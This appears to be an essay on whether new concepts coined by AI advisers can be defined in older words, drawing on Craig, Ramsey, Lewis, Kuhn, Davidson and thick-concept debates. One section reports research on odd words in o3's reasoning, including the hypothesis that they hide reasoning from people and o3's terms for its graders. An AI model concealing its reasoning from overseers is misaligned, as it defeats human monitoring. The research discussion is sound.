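Suppose the adviser introduces "murn", a trait of some patients, and claims that every patient who loses her sense of smell on the memory drug has murn, and that every patient with murn forgets faces within a year. It follows that every patient who loses her sense of smell on the drug forgets faces within a year. The delegates could keep that conclusion and drop the term "murn".

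The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that something similar to defining new words in old ones is always possible. If a machine could list a theory's axioms, then there is another list of axioms, written only in old words, that implies exactly the same old-word sentences. To construct this list, Craig numbered all the proofs in the theory. Whenever a proof ends in an old-word sentence, the new axiom is that sentence repeated as many times as the proof's number, joined by "and". If proof 3 ends in $B$, the new axiom is "$B$ and $B$ and $B$". The repetition serves only to make the list checkable, since anyone can count the copies and look up the proof with that number.

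Craig's theorem supports premise 3 less than it seems to. Its list of old-word sentences is usually infinite, and people need the original theory, with its new terms, to write it. The theorem also doesn't translate sentences that use the new terms. "The widower has murn" has no counterpart on the list, which preserves only the theory's results that contain no new terms.

Hempel's main reply was that scientists reason inductively as well as deductively, drawing conclusions that the evidence makes probable. He used the example of white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oil and ether, and burns the skin. It also catches fire at about 30°C. A chemist who finds a lump with the smell, the solubility and the effect on skin can infer that it is probably white phosphorus and that she should therefore keep it cool.

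These laws describe how white phosphorus behaves, but none of them gives a sufficient condition for a lump to be white phosphorus. If no white phosphorus existed, they would all be true no matter how lumps behaved. The only sentences in the older words that follow from them are therefore logical truths, and Craig's list contains only those sentences. A chemist who had only that list would have no reason to keep the lump cool.

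The reply has a gap, because evidence for a hypothesis isn't always evidence for what follows from it. Learning that a playing card is black doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, but the chance that it is an ace stays at one in thirteen. Hempel needed to show that the chemist's inference doesn't fail in the same way. A critic can also propose a statistical law in old words, such as "Most lumps with these properties catch fire at 30°C", though someone would first have to find out how often such lumps catch fire at that temperature. Hempel showed that Craig's list is a poor substitute for the theory, which leaves open whether another substitute in old words would be better. An assembly that bans a term it can't define may still lose useful predictions, even if it can deduce everything it could before.

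### Describing a term by its role

Frank Ramsey found a way to keep a theory's content and drop its unfamiliar words. In 1929, he proposed replacing each new term with "some property" or "something". For murn, this gives:

All patients who lose their sense of smell on the drug share a property, and every patient with that property forgets faces within a year.

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. The same old-word sentences follow from it as from the original theory.

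Carnap used the Ramsey sentence to separate what a theory claims from what its terms mean. An assembly needs the same separation when a term has no complete definition. The Ramsey sentence is the factual claim, and delegates can debate it like any other. A conditional gives the meaning: if some property fits the two claims about murn, then murn does. The conditional can go into the glossary because it adds no claim that people could state in the old words.

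However, a Ramsey sentence replaces a whole theory, not its individual sentences. Suppose the widower forgets faces but can still smell. Adding "and he has it" keeps the Ramsey sentence true, because the property could belong to every patient who forgets faces within a year. Adding "and he lacks it" also keeps it true, because the property could instead belong only to patients who lose their sense of smell. Since both versions are true, neither translates "The widower has murn". Ramsey compared such statements to sentences in a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story.

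In 1970, David Lewis gave a method for turning descriptions of this kind into definitions, which works for several terms at once. He later illustrated it with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once the victim's partner in the goldfields of Uganda. Y and Z met in a bar in Reading last week. Y put a bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a piece of lead pipe in the billiard room. The three names are new to the listeners, but the story tells them what each one means. X is the first member of the only trio who did all this, and Y and Z are the second and third.

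For a theory $T$ with two new names, Lewis's definition of the first is

$$t_1 = \text{the } x \text{ such that } \exists y\,\forall u\,\forall v\,\big(T(u,v) \leftrightarrow u = x \wedge v = y\big)$$

In words, $t_1$ is the first member of the only pair that fits the theory. The formula contains neither new name, so the definition isn't circular, even though the theory describes each thing partly by its relation to the other. The base vocabulary is the same as Lewis's old words, which are any words people understood before the theory was proposed.

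The method works only if exactly one set of things fits the claims. If the detective described Y and Z in exactly the same way, two assignments of people to the names would fit, and the names would refer to no one. Murn has this problem, because many properties fit the adviser's two claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one remedy is to consider only properties that mark real divisions in nature. "Murn" might then refer to a single genetic variant, if exactly one fits. Applied strictly, the method also fails when any detail is wrong. If X fired two shots and the detective said three, nobody fits the story, so a sensible version has to allow mistakes in the less important details. George Bealer argued in 1978 that Lewis's formulas aren't proper definitions. The encyclopedia reports that Balcarras (2026) agrees with him but defends the approach with qualifications.

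The Dutch logician Evert Beth settled in 1953 when a set of claims is enough to guarantee a definition. Suppose two people accept the same claims about a term and agree on every fact in old words. If the claims then force them to apply the term to exactly the same things, the claims define it implicitly. Beth proved that in first-order logic, which generalises about things but not about their properties, an explicit definition then exists too. To write this in symbols, let $T$ be the claims about murn, and let $T'$ be the same claims with a second word, $M'$, in place of $M$. Then

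$$\text{if}\quad T, T' \vdash \forall x\,\big(M(x) \leftrightarrow M'(x)\big), \quad\text{then}\quad T \vdash \forall x\,\big(M(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)\big)$$

for some description $\varphi$ in old words.

The adviser's first two claims don't define murn implicitly, because delegates could follow both and still apply the word differently. One could apply it only to patients who lose their sense of smell, and another to everyone who forgets faces. Suppose the adviser adds two rules. A patient under 60 has murn if and only if she loses her sense of smell, and a patient aged 60 or over has it if and only if she forgets faces within a year. Each rule is a partial definition, but together they cover everyone. Combining them gives the explicit definition that Beth's theorem guarantees: a patient has murn if she is under 60 and loses her sense of smell, or is 60 or over and forgets faces within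 a year.

An assembly can use this as a test without doing any logic. If two delegates can follow every stated rule for a word, agree on all the other facts and still classify a patient differently, nobody can extract a complete definition from the rules. If no such disagreement is possible, it is worth looking for a definition, though it may be far longer than the rules.

### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. They said a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb no more phlogiston. Joseph Priestley heated red mercury oxide and got a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He called this gas, which we now call oxygen, "dephlogisticated air".

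The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that modern English has no translation of "phlogiston". Chemists learned the word together with others whose meanings have since changed, such as "principle" and "element", and each word helped fix the meaning of the rest. A historian can learn the whole group, much as a child learns a first language, and then teach it to readers. But Kuhn insisted that learning a language isn't the same as translating it. Someone fluent in two languages can still find sentences in one that can't be expressed in the other.

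Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that a translator can translate each use of a term according to its context. Priestley had breathed oxygen, so a translator can write "oxygen" where Priestley describes how it felt to breathe "dephlogisticated air". Where Priestley explains the gas as air without phlogiston, the term refers to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist, and the translator can explain the mistake.

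Kuhn answered in 1983 that translating Priestley's single expression differently in different sentences breaks up the text. Priestley had reasons for moving from one sentence to the next, and a reader who finds "oxygen" in one and a note about a mistake in the next can't see them.

Kitcher's method is enough for someone who wants to know what Priestley discovered, but not for someone who wants to follow his thinking. The translation requirement is less strict than Kuhn's standard for translation, because a definition may be much longer than the word, and people can keep using the word afterwards. Lewis's method also works for words that people learned as a set. It would define phlogiston roughly as the substance that burning things give off, that metals lose when they turn to powder in a fire, and that air can absorb only a limited amount of. Nothing fits this description, so the word refers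 to nothing, but a reader can still use the description to see why Priestley expected candles to burn well in air without phlogiston.

Kuhn's argument still matters for how an assembly writes its glossary. If an adviser introduces five related terms, defining each one in a separate one-line entry may be useless. The glossary should describe the whole group in one entry, including any familiar words, like "principle", whose meanings have changed.

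### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to speak of a language we could never translate. He started from how people come to understand a stranger's words.

1. We can't work out what a speaker's words mean without some idea of what she believes, and we can't work out what she believes without some idea of what her words mean.
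2. The only way in is to assume that she is mostly right about the world, as we see it, and to match her sentences with circumstances.
3. If this never worked, we would have no evidence that her noises were a language.
4. If it works for most of her sentences, we can describe the remaining differences against a background of agreement, and nothing forces us to call them differences in concepts instead of differences in belief.

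Davidson illustrated the last step with two similar kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. A ketch sails past, and your companion admires the "yawl". He may have misjudged the boat, or may use the word differently from you. If he clearly saw where the masts stood, you'll probably translate his "yawl" as your "ketch".

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend on what we can understand. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that they could come to describe everything that exists, and they would be wrong, because much of physics would always be beyond them. There may likewise be things that more capable minds could describe and we could not.

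Nagel's objection is good, because step 3 shows only that we would lack evidence of a language, not that there would be no language. Step 4 is more useful to an assembly. An AI adviser that speaks fluent English shares a great deal of background with the delegates, so they can usually treat an unfamiliar term as they would the odd use of "yawl", by finding out when the adviser applies it. But Davidson's argument doesn't limit how long the explanation of a term might be.

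### AI concepts with no matching words

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that Davidson dismissed. In their thought experiment, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to several instances: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unnamed disease, but it might also fit none of our categories, so that no word or phrase of ours refers to it.

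They give two reasons why Davidson's method might fail here. We might recognise that the system was classifying things intelligently but find that none of our categories divides them the same way. Or the method might not apply at all, because it relies on beliefs and desires and the system might have neither. The second reason applies better to a program that sorts data than to the AI agents that now carry out long tasks, since people can often tell what an agent is trying to do.

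The example shows that such a concept is possible, but not that anyone has found one. Finding a computer's concept that has no definition in old words is also harder than it looks, because the program that does the sorting is itself a long series of additions and multiplications applied to records that people can describe. If the concept is whatever the program picks out, the program is a definition in old words, though nobody could understand it. If the program only approximates the concept, even this definition is slightly wrong. In practice, a concept counts as indefinable when every correct definition is too long to follow.

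A definition can also be far too short. Cappelen and Dever imagine introducing the word "gloobish" for whatever has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes. This definition passes both logical tests but doesn't explain what the feature is. An adviser could technically satisfy the translation requirement with "A tavel is any treatment that I would classify as a tavel". The requirement should therefore exclude definitions that refer to the adviser's own judgement.

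Cappelen and Dever propose two ways forward when an AI's concept can't be translated into ours. The first, "bridging", is to find a human concept that is similar to the AI's or overlaps with it. Like a description of a painting in words, this would capture only part of the original, but it would be useful as long as nobody mistook it for the whole. The second, "integration", is to learn to use the AI's concept ourselves. Examples may be enough to teach a concept that only sorts things into those that fall under it and those that don't. They might not be enough to teach a system that draws maps by its own rules, mixing distance with time and politics, because people wouldn't know what the parts of the map represented.

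### Odd words in o3's reasoning

A new word may have no meaning at all, unlike those discussed so far, which had meanings even if they were hard to state. The reasoning that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, wrote before answering contained phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". It also used words like "vantage" and "overshadow" where they made no apparent sense.

1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, lists six possible explanations. The odd words might be:

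- a more efficient private language,
- an attempt to hide the reasoning from people,
- the result of ordinary drift, since training rewarded correct answers and not clear wording,
- a meaningless habit that happened to accompany success, like an athlete's lucky socks,
- filler that helps the model to break out of a rut,
- the product of two learned routines that interfere with each other.

There would be much to define only under the first three explanations. Hiding seems unlikely, because o3 used "marinade" less in tests of its alignment, where it would have had more reason to hide something, than on dull science questions. The word was about 6,900 times as common in its reasoning during those tests as in ordinary text, compared with about 8,300 times as common on the science questions.

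Some of o3's words did have a meaning. Research that OpenAI published in March 2026 found that, as training went on, o3 increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading its work. A reader could define these words from their contexts, but would have to specify which stage of training each definition applied to, because the meanings changed. The researchers contrast these terms with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appeared when the reasoning broke down.

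People still dispute how much unreadable reasoning contributes to a model's answers. Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. When the model QwQ had to answer using only the readable part of its reasoning, its wrong answers rose by 36%. But when it answered each question 100 times, its less readable attempts were about as accurate as the others. Jose concluded that the models were probably not thinking in alien concepts that outperform ordinary language.

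A repeat test did not reproduce part of that evidence. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist retested another of the models, DeepSeek's R1, using a different hosting company. R1's average unreadability score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and the model answered more questions correctly. The original host had probably set it up badly. Jose accepted the criticism and agreed that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims.

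A later paper, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), traced the origin of the word "wait", which many models write before they reconsider a step. It examined 18 cases in which a model hardly used the word before developers began rewarding it for correct answers. In 17 of them, "wait" stayed rare, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. But 13 of 14 models that started without the word picked it up when developers trained them on written-out reasoning. So models may have inherited some of their odd habits from text instead of inventing them, though "wait" is a much more ordinary word than "disclaim".

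Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that rewarding only correct answers sets no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language. They also trained three small models on school mathematics problems. For two of the three, the reasoning became harder for outside models to follow than when the same models learned from worked solutions. Initially identical copies of those two models also drifted in different directions. If larger models behave the same way, a glossary of one model's private vocabulary may not work for another.

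The words "disclaim" and "illusions" appeared in o3's working notes, and o3 wasn't proposing them to anyone as concepts. But the same thing could happen with an adviser's term. Before defining such a term, delegates should give the adviser the same cases on different days, in fresh conversations, and see whether it sorts them the same way. If it doesn't, the term may not have a single meaning to define.

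### Four grades of definability

Some useful new concepts have no usable definition in older words, but these exceptions are more limited than talk of alien concepts suggests. Terms with stable meanings fall into four grades.

| Grade | What people can write in old words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully definable | A phrase that can replace the term in any ordinary statement of fact | "Specific gravity" and "tavel" |
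| Jointly definable | One description of a whole group of terms, which gives each its meaning | "Phlogiston" and the words chemists learned with it |
| Partially definable | Rules that settle some cases and leave others open | "Soluble", if people define it only by the test in water |
| Learnable only from examples | No definition that people can follow, though they can sort examples | Perhaps the factor behind the early deaths |

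The grade depends on what people already know and have decided, so it can change. "Murn" was only partially definable until the adviser added the rules about age. If delegates learn some genetics, they may be able to define in a sentence what previously took a page. Sorting examples can also lead to a definition, because people who can classify new cases reliably may later work out what the cases have in common.

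The lowest grade needs the most caution, since failing to find a definition doesn't show that none exists. The adviser may not have tried very hard. An assembly that accepts a term based only on examples should keep the proposed definitions and the cases each one got wrong, so that someone can try again later.

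## What can be lost even when the definition is correct?

An accurate definition specifies which things a term applies to, but people may also have used the term to keep long reasoning short, guide their judgement of new cases, or make a complaint that others would understand. Most of these uses survive if the assembly lets people use the term once they have defined it, accepts words like "bad" and "worse" in definitions, and treats every first definition as a draft.

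### Definitions built on definitions

Suppose the assembly uses "tavel" to define further terms, and uses those to define others. If every definition contains three terms from the level below, a term $d$ levels up expands into $3^d$ phrases in the base vocabulary, which is 9 phrases at two levels and 729 at six. At ten words a phrase, a term six levels up would take about 24 pages to write out, and nobody could reason with it in that form.

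Mathematics has far more extreme cases. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, calculated the length of one definition of the number 1 with every abbreviation written out. The definition comes from a textbook by Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who published under a single name. In full it has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, enough to fill more than a million books. A later edition also defined "ordered pair", which the first had treated as basic, and this raised the length to about $2.4 \times 10^{54}$ symbols. But Mathias also found a definition of 1 in the same system that needs only 176 symbols, so a very long expansion may just be a sign of poor drafting.

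*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured how long entries in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, become when every definition is unfolded into basic terms. The typical unfolded length roughly doubled with each level of definitions, and the longest entry came to about $10^{104}$ basic terms. But the median length of the entries as people wrote them stayed between about 50 and 120 words and symbols, however many levels lay beneath them.

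### An obvious inference with an impossible proof

The logician George Boolos published a "curious inference" in 1987 that shows how much people can depend on a higher-level notion. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets it out. Three premises describe a function of two positive whole numbers:

$$f(n,1)=2, \qquad f(1,x+1)=f(1,x)+2, \qquad f(n+1,x+1)=f\big(n,\,f(n+1,x)\big)$$

Two more premises are that 1 has some property $D$, and that whenever a number has $D$, so does the next number. The conclusion is that $f(5,5)$ has $D$. This is easy to see, because $f(5,5)$ is a whole number and, by these two premises, every whole number from 1 up has $D$.

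But $f(5,5)$ is enormous. The premises make $f(1,x)$ equal to $2x$ and $f(2,x)$ equal to $2^x$, while $f(3,x)$ is a tower of $x$ twos, each the exponent of the one below. So $f(3,4)$ is 65,536 (Ketland's figure of 64,536 is a slip), and $f(4,4)$ is a tower of 65,536 twos. First-order logic can't generalise about properties or collections, and Boolos estimated that any first-order proof of the conclusion needs at least $f(4,4)$ symbols, which is more than the universe has room for.

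With one new notion, the proof takes less than a page.

1. Call a collection closed if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, also contains the next number.
2. Call a number reachable if it belongs to every closed collection.
3. Show that $f$ always gives a reachable number when it starts from reachable numbers.
4. The things with property $D$ form a closed collection, by the last two premises.
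5. The number 5 is reachable, so $f(5,5)$ is reachable, and therefore has $D$.

Ketland's everyday examples are less extreme. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two share a house. Anyone who can use numbers sees this immediately, but a first-order proof that avoids numbers and refers only to individual people and houses would probably need more than 100 million symbols. The sentence "There are at least one million books in Cambridge University library" would be about 10 kilometres long if written without numbers.

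A term can be worth keeping even if it passes the test of conservativeness, meaning that it adds no new conclusions in the old words. Ketland notes that a stronger system can make proofs vastly shorter even when it is conservative. Without the term, an assembly might never finish deriving a conclusion that follows in principle.

Finding the right notion can also be the hardest part of solving a problem. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers, which couldn't solve it unaided. When the researchers supplied two definitions, much like those of "closed" and "reachable", a prover called E found a short proof in 13.8 seconds without being given the intermediate steps. With the two definitions merged into one, it took 0.3 seconds. An adviser that coins a good term may likewise have done most of the delegates'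 thinking for them, which gives them reason to both value the term and examine it.

### Defining once and using freely

Under the translation requirement, a term needs only one definition before people may use it. Mathematicians work this way, and they use terms whose definitions would be longer than any library if written out in full.

Looking up the definitions also takes much less work than reading 729 different phrases, because most of the phrases are repeats. Suppose there are only three terms at each level below the sixth, and each definition uses all three terms from the level beneath it. Then the glossary needs only 16 entries. The 729 phrases are three phrases repeated 243 times each, and a delegate who reads the entries in order reads each phrase only a few times.

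Taken literally, though, the requirement would put all 729 phrases into the entry for the sixth-level term. The rule against circular definitions solves this too, because it lets each entry use terms defined earlier. The base vocabulary also has to be rich enough to define the terms people need. Boolos's "reachable" is easy to explain in English as "what you get to from 1 by adding 1 again and again", but nobody can define it in first-order logic. An assembly that permitted very few words might likewise be unable to define some useful term.

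Not every new term saves effort. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof, and the AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Intermediate claims made 40% of the AI-written proofs larger than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. If an adviser's coinages are similar, many will be used only once, and the assembly would lose nothing by writing those out in full.

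### What a neutral description leaves out

Any good term is economical, but thick concepts such as "cruel", "courageous" and "chaste" present a different difficulty because they describe and evaluate at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", which evaluate a thing but barely describe it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the term in 1985, thought that thick concepts both guide action and depend on facts about the world.

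John McDowell argued in 1981 that a thick concept cannot be defined by giving a neutral description of what the word applies to and adding a separate note that speakers approve or disapprove of such things. Williams took up the argument.

1. If a neutral description settled what "chaste" applies to, an outsider could learn it and classify new cases correctly without any idea of why the community cares about chastity.
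2. No outsider could do this.
3. So no neutral description settles what "chaste" applies to.

The second premise is plausible. Suppose an outsider has noted that the community calls long skirts chaste and private meetings between unmarried people unchaste. An engaged couple then asks whether they may talk by video every night. Her notes don't cover this, and she can extend them sensibly only if she has some idea of what the rules are meant to protect. Williams asked only that such a person grasp the word's point in imagination, not that she share the community's values.

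If the argument is right, a glossary of neutral descriptions would mislead people about every thick term in it. Even if an entry fit every past case, a delegate who relied on it would still misapply the term in the next one.

### Evaluation inside the definition

In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) accept the second premise but deny that it makes thick concepts indefinable. In their view, McDowell and Williams considered only the simplest kind of definition, a complete neutral description with praise or blame attached. That kind suits an insult such as "Kraut". They offer two better patterns, both using thin words such as "good" in the definition itself.

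One pattern of definition gives the general type of feature that matters but leaves the exact feature open. On this account, calling a distribution just means saying that it is good and that some feature of how it shares things out makes any distribution with that feature good. If one person thinks the feature is equality and another thinks it is reward according to merit, they disagree about which distributions are just but mean the same thing by the word. Neither can call helping a stranger "distributively just", because that isn't a way of sharing things out.

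In the other pattern, the description itself contains an evaluation. An act of integrity is good because it involves sticking to a good goal despite temptation. A man who keeps building his beer-mat collection while Nazism rises doesn't show integrity, however firmly he sticks to it, because the goal isn't worth it. Similarly, the Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because what they defended was worth more than the harm they risked, but someone who risks death to keep a nickel from a robber is foolhardy.

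The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that "cruel" can't mean "causes deep suffering", because surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop her fulfilling her talent may be cruel without causing any pain. Elstein and Hurka handle both cases by defining cruelty as causing something bad for a person, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons had neither attitude, and losing a great talent is bad for the young person even if it causes her no pain.

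They claim only to have answered one argument, and the dispute continues. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out to clarify the view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick. The reply is still good news for an assembly, because "good", "bad" and "worse" are among the oldest words people have, and the translation requirement allows definitions that aren't neutral.

### "Tavel" as a thick concept

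The official definition of "tavel" is morally neutral, so McDowell's argument doesn't affect it. Suppose a man refuses a drug because his delusions convince him that his doctors are poisoners. They give it to him anyway, and he is glad of it for the rest of his life, but without it he would have gone on refusing. His treatment is a tavel, like the widower's. An outsider who knew these facts could classify both cases without judging whether either treatment was wrong.

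But suppose delegates have begun to use "tavel" as a criticism. They call the widower's drug a tavel but refuse to call the deluded man's one. They are sorting treatments by whether the patient's approval is worth anything, and a newcomer who relies on the glossary will misclassify the deluded man's case.

Elstein and Hurka's second pattern suggests a definition that fits the new use:

A tavel is a treatment that the patient always approves of afterward, but only because it made them worse at judging it. The treatment is bad for that reason.

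The widower's drug is still a tavel because he has lost the memories he would need to judge it, while the deluded man's treatment isn't one because he has become a better judge. A harder case would be a drug that dulls a mother's grief for her dead child but leaves her memories intact. Delegates who think she understands through grief how much the child mattered will say the drug makes her a worse judge, and those who think grief impairs her thinking will say it makes her a better one. The definition can't settle this, but it makes clear what they disagree about.

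A definition on the first pattern would be less specific, describing a tavel as a treatment that is wrong because of something about how it produces approval. That could be useful early on, when delegates agree that something is wrong with the widower's drug but can't yet say what, though it would be a poor basis for a law.

A defender of McDowell could object that the delegates have to decide whether a treatment is a tavel before they can tell whether it made someone a worse judge. Elstein and Hurka answer a similar objection about integrity by asking how someone could know that a goal is worth dying for and not know whether it is worth sticking to despite distractions. The same answer works here, because people already know that drunkenness and bribes make a juror a worse judge. They can apply that knowledge to patients without first deciding what counts as a tavel.

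Defining a term with general words like "good" and "bad" might not work for an alien concept. The philosopher Allan Gibbard thinks that calling something "lewd" involves a particular feeling of shock and censure, not just general disapproval. Elstein and Hurka leave that feeling out and write "wrong" instead. If an AI system's concept depended on an attitude that humans don't have, "good" and "bad" might capture it only roughly, and delegates would make mistakes where the rough version differs from the original.

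The advice to let opposing sides agree on the wording of a definition is meant to remove slant, but following it might also remove "worse judge", since delegates who favour the drug would object to it. The assembly can tell slant from meaning by asking whether a change of wording would change the verdict on any case. Replacing "manufactures" with "brings about" changes no verdict, so "manufactures" was only slant. Deleting "left the patient a worse judge" would make the deluded man's treatment count as a tavel again, so those words are part of the meaning and should stay.

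### How "sexual harassment" got its name

A term can also make an experience easier to talk about. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells the philosopher Miranda Fricker's best-known example, the story of Carmita Wood. Wood began work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966, and a promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and stood where she could see him, jiggling his hand in his pocket. The stress gave her chronic pain in her arm. The university turned down her request for a transfer, and she quit in 1974.

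When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were "personal", and the official refused her claim. After losing an appeal, she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, who belonged to a feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting, but to advertise it they needed a name for the behaviour, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

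Fricker calls what happened in the benefits office a hermeneutical injustice. Someone suffers this when she can't make an important experience understood, largely because people like her have had too little say in forming the concepts everyone uses. Wood had phrases such as "he made me uncomfortable", but they didn't fit her experience well. Fricker also thinks Wood couldn't make full sense of the experience herself. Clanchy reports that several later writers doubt this, because Wood knew enough to take her problem to a feminist group.

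If they are right, Wood lacked a way to make her point, and a full description in old words would not have completely replaced the name. She could in principle have described each incident to the official, but that would have sounded like a complaint about one man. The name presented his conduct as a recognisable kind of wrong that happened to many women, and therefore as a reason for quitting that an office might have to accept.

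### Would the requirement have delayed it?

The translation requirement would not have applied to the group in 1975, because it covers only terms that come from an AI system. But today someone in Wood's position might well describe her experience to a chatbot and get a name for it. If she used that name in a deliberation, the requirement would apply.

The delay would probably be short. The group already had the examples, and both "sexual" and "harassment" were familiar words. An AI system can draft a definition in seconds. The delay could be longer when people know something is wrong but can't yet say what. In 1963 Betty Friedan wrote of "the problem that has no name", meaning a dissatisfaction among American women. A strict chairperson could have ruled the phrase out of order because it lacked a definition. An assembly should let people put such a phrase on the agenda as a question, with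 examples, before anyone can define it.

A more serious risk is that the first definition would be too narrow and remain in use. A natural first attempt, "unwanted sexual touching at work", would have left out the professor's hand in his pocket. People spent years working out what the term should cover. The US Supreme Court did not accept until 1986 that sexual harassment could be illegal even if the victim lost no pay or promotion. If the group had needed a final definition before its first meeting, it might have excluded women whose stories it hadn't yet heard.

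The familiar words were not fully adequate either. Maitra (2018), in *New Words for Old Wrongs*, argues that labels such as "sexual harassment" help by presenting an experience as a new instance of a wrong people already recognise, but also distort that experience. For example, "harassment" normally suggests repeated pestering, so a single serious incident may not seem to count. "Sexual" suggests desire, though some men behave this way to drive women out of a job. A definition can correct these impressions by stating that one incident is enough and that the motive doesn't matter, which is a reason to require definitions.

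The assembly already has someone in a position like Wood's. The widower's daughter, whose letter the adviser filed under "patient satisfaction", has no short answer to "But he's glad he took it." With "tavel" she could say that the drug produced his gladness. She should help check the definition, because she is more likely than the adviser to notice if it doesn't cover her father's case.

### Understanding, judgement and motivation

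The charge that translation "strips out value" can refer to two different losses. Translation makes language less useful when people have to reason with full definitions instead of short words, because they can no longer follow arguments that were easy with the short words. It removes evaluation when a glossary replaces a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates, with a neutral description. People may still understand every sentence in the glossary, but they judge new cases less well. An assembly can prevent both losses by how it writes and applies its rule.

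Wood's case also involves understanding, but mostly other people's. A definition would have helped the official see what she meant, but it wouldn't have filled the public meeting, because women needed a name they could recognise on a poster and connect with their own lives.

Motivation can be lost even when the definition is correct, and a better definition may not restore it. McDowell himself thought someone could learn to apply a community's concept without sharing the community's admiration for the things it covers. Likewise, a delegate can apply the evaluative definition of "tavel" correctly, agree that a treatment is bad, and still not care much. People raise the same complaint when they argue over whether religious language keeps its force in secular words.

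It is less clear that the assembly should want to keep the extra motivation when an AI introduced the term. Wood's group cared about the wrong before they had a name for it, so the name helped them act on a concern they already had. If delegates grow alarmed about tavels only after the adviser supplies the word, the alarm may come from the word itself. The assembly could check by giving half the delegates a draft clause that uses "tavel" and the other half the same clause with the definition written out. If the first group is much more in favor of a ban, the delegates should find out why before they vote.

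## What have experiments found when difficult concepts are put into ordinary words?

Psychologists often compare a text that uses a technical term with one that explains the idea in ordinary words. Readers find the plain version easier, and some studies suggest that it makes them too sure of their own judgement. Most of these experiments measured how a text felt to read, not whether readers could apply the concept afterwards. Work on language models and chess players comes closer to measuring that, and it suggests a practical test for definitions.

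### Definitions alongside the jargon

The translation requirement lets people keep using a term once someone has defined it. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested a similar arrangement with 650 American adults. Everyone read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions with everyday substitutes. Some readers of the technical versions could hold the mouse over a term to see its definition, which used the same words as the plain version.

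Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) gives a technical and a plain description of a surgical robot. The technical version referred to "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version said that programming made the robot's movements "more precise and less shaky".

Readers rated the plain versions easier to read than the technical ones, with averages of 5.27 and 4.57 on a seven-point scale. Access to definitions made no measurable difference. Readers who found the text harder also resisted its message more, saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less, though the study's design can't show that the difficulty caused these reactions.

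Hillary Shulman led a second analysis of the same participants, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*. Those who had read jargon reported less interest in science and felt less able to understand it, whether or not they were given definitions. Shulman's explanation is that difficult words make readers feel they don't belong.

This is a less serious problem for the translation requirement than it sounds. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure comprehension, so the definitions may have helped people understand a text that still felt hard. Readers also saw the definitions only if they chose to open them. The text had thirty technical terms in nine sentences, far more than an assembly would face if its adviser coined a word every few days. The sensible response is to introduce few terms at a time and define each one in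 the text before using it, instead of in a glossary.

The robot example also shows how a plain version can lose part of the meaning. Motion scaling turns a surgeon's large hand movements into small movements of the instruments. The plain version, "more precise", describes the benefit but not the mechanism. Someone who knew only that version couldn't tell whether a robot that just filters out trembling has motion scaling.

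### Jargon that hides a gap

Undefined jargon can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations tested were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. For example, one explained why some candy gives off sparks when crushed by saying that crushing candy can result in visible light. The researchers then added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. Across several such topics, added jargon made circular explanations 0.68 points more satisfying, on ratings that averaged about 3.

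Adding jargon to complete explanations made no clear difference to how satisfying people found them, and replacing plain words with jargon made the explanations less satisfying.

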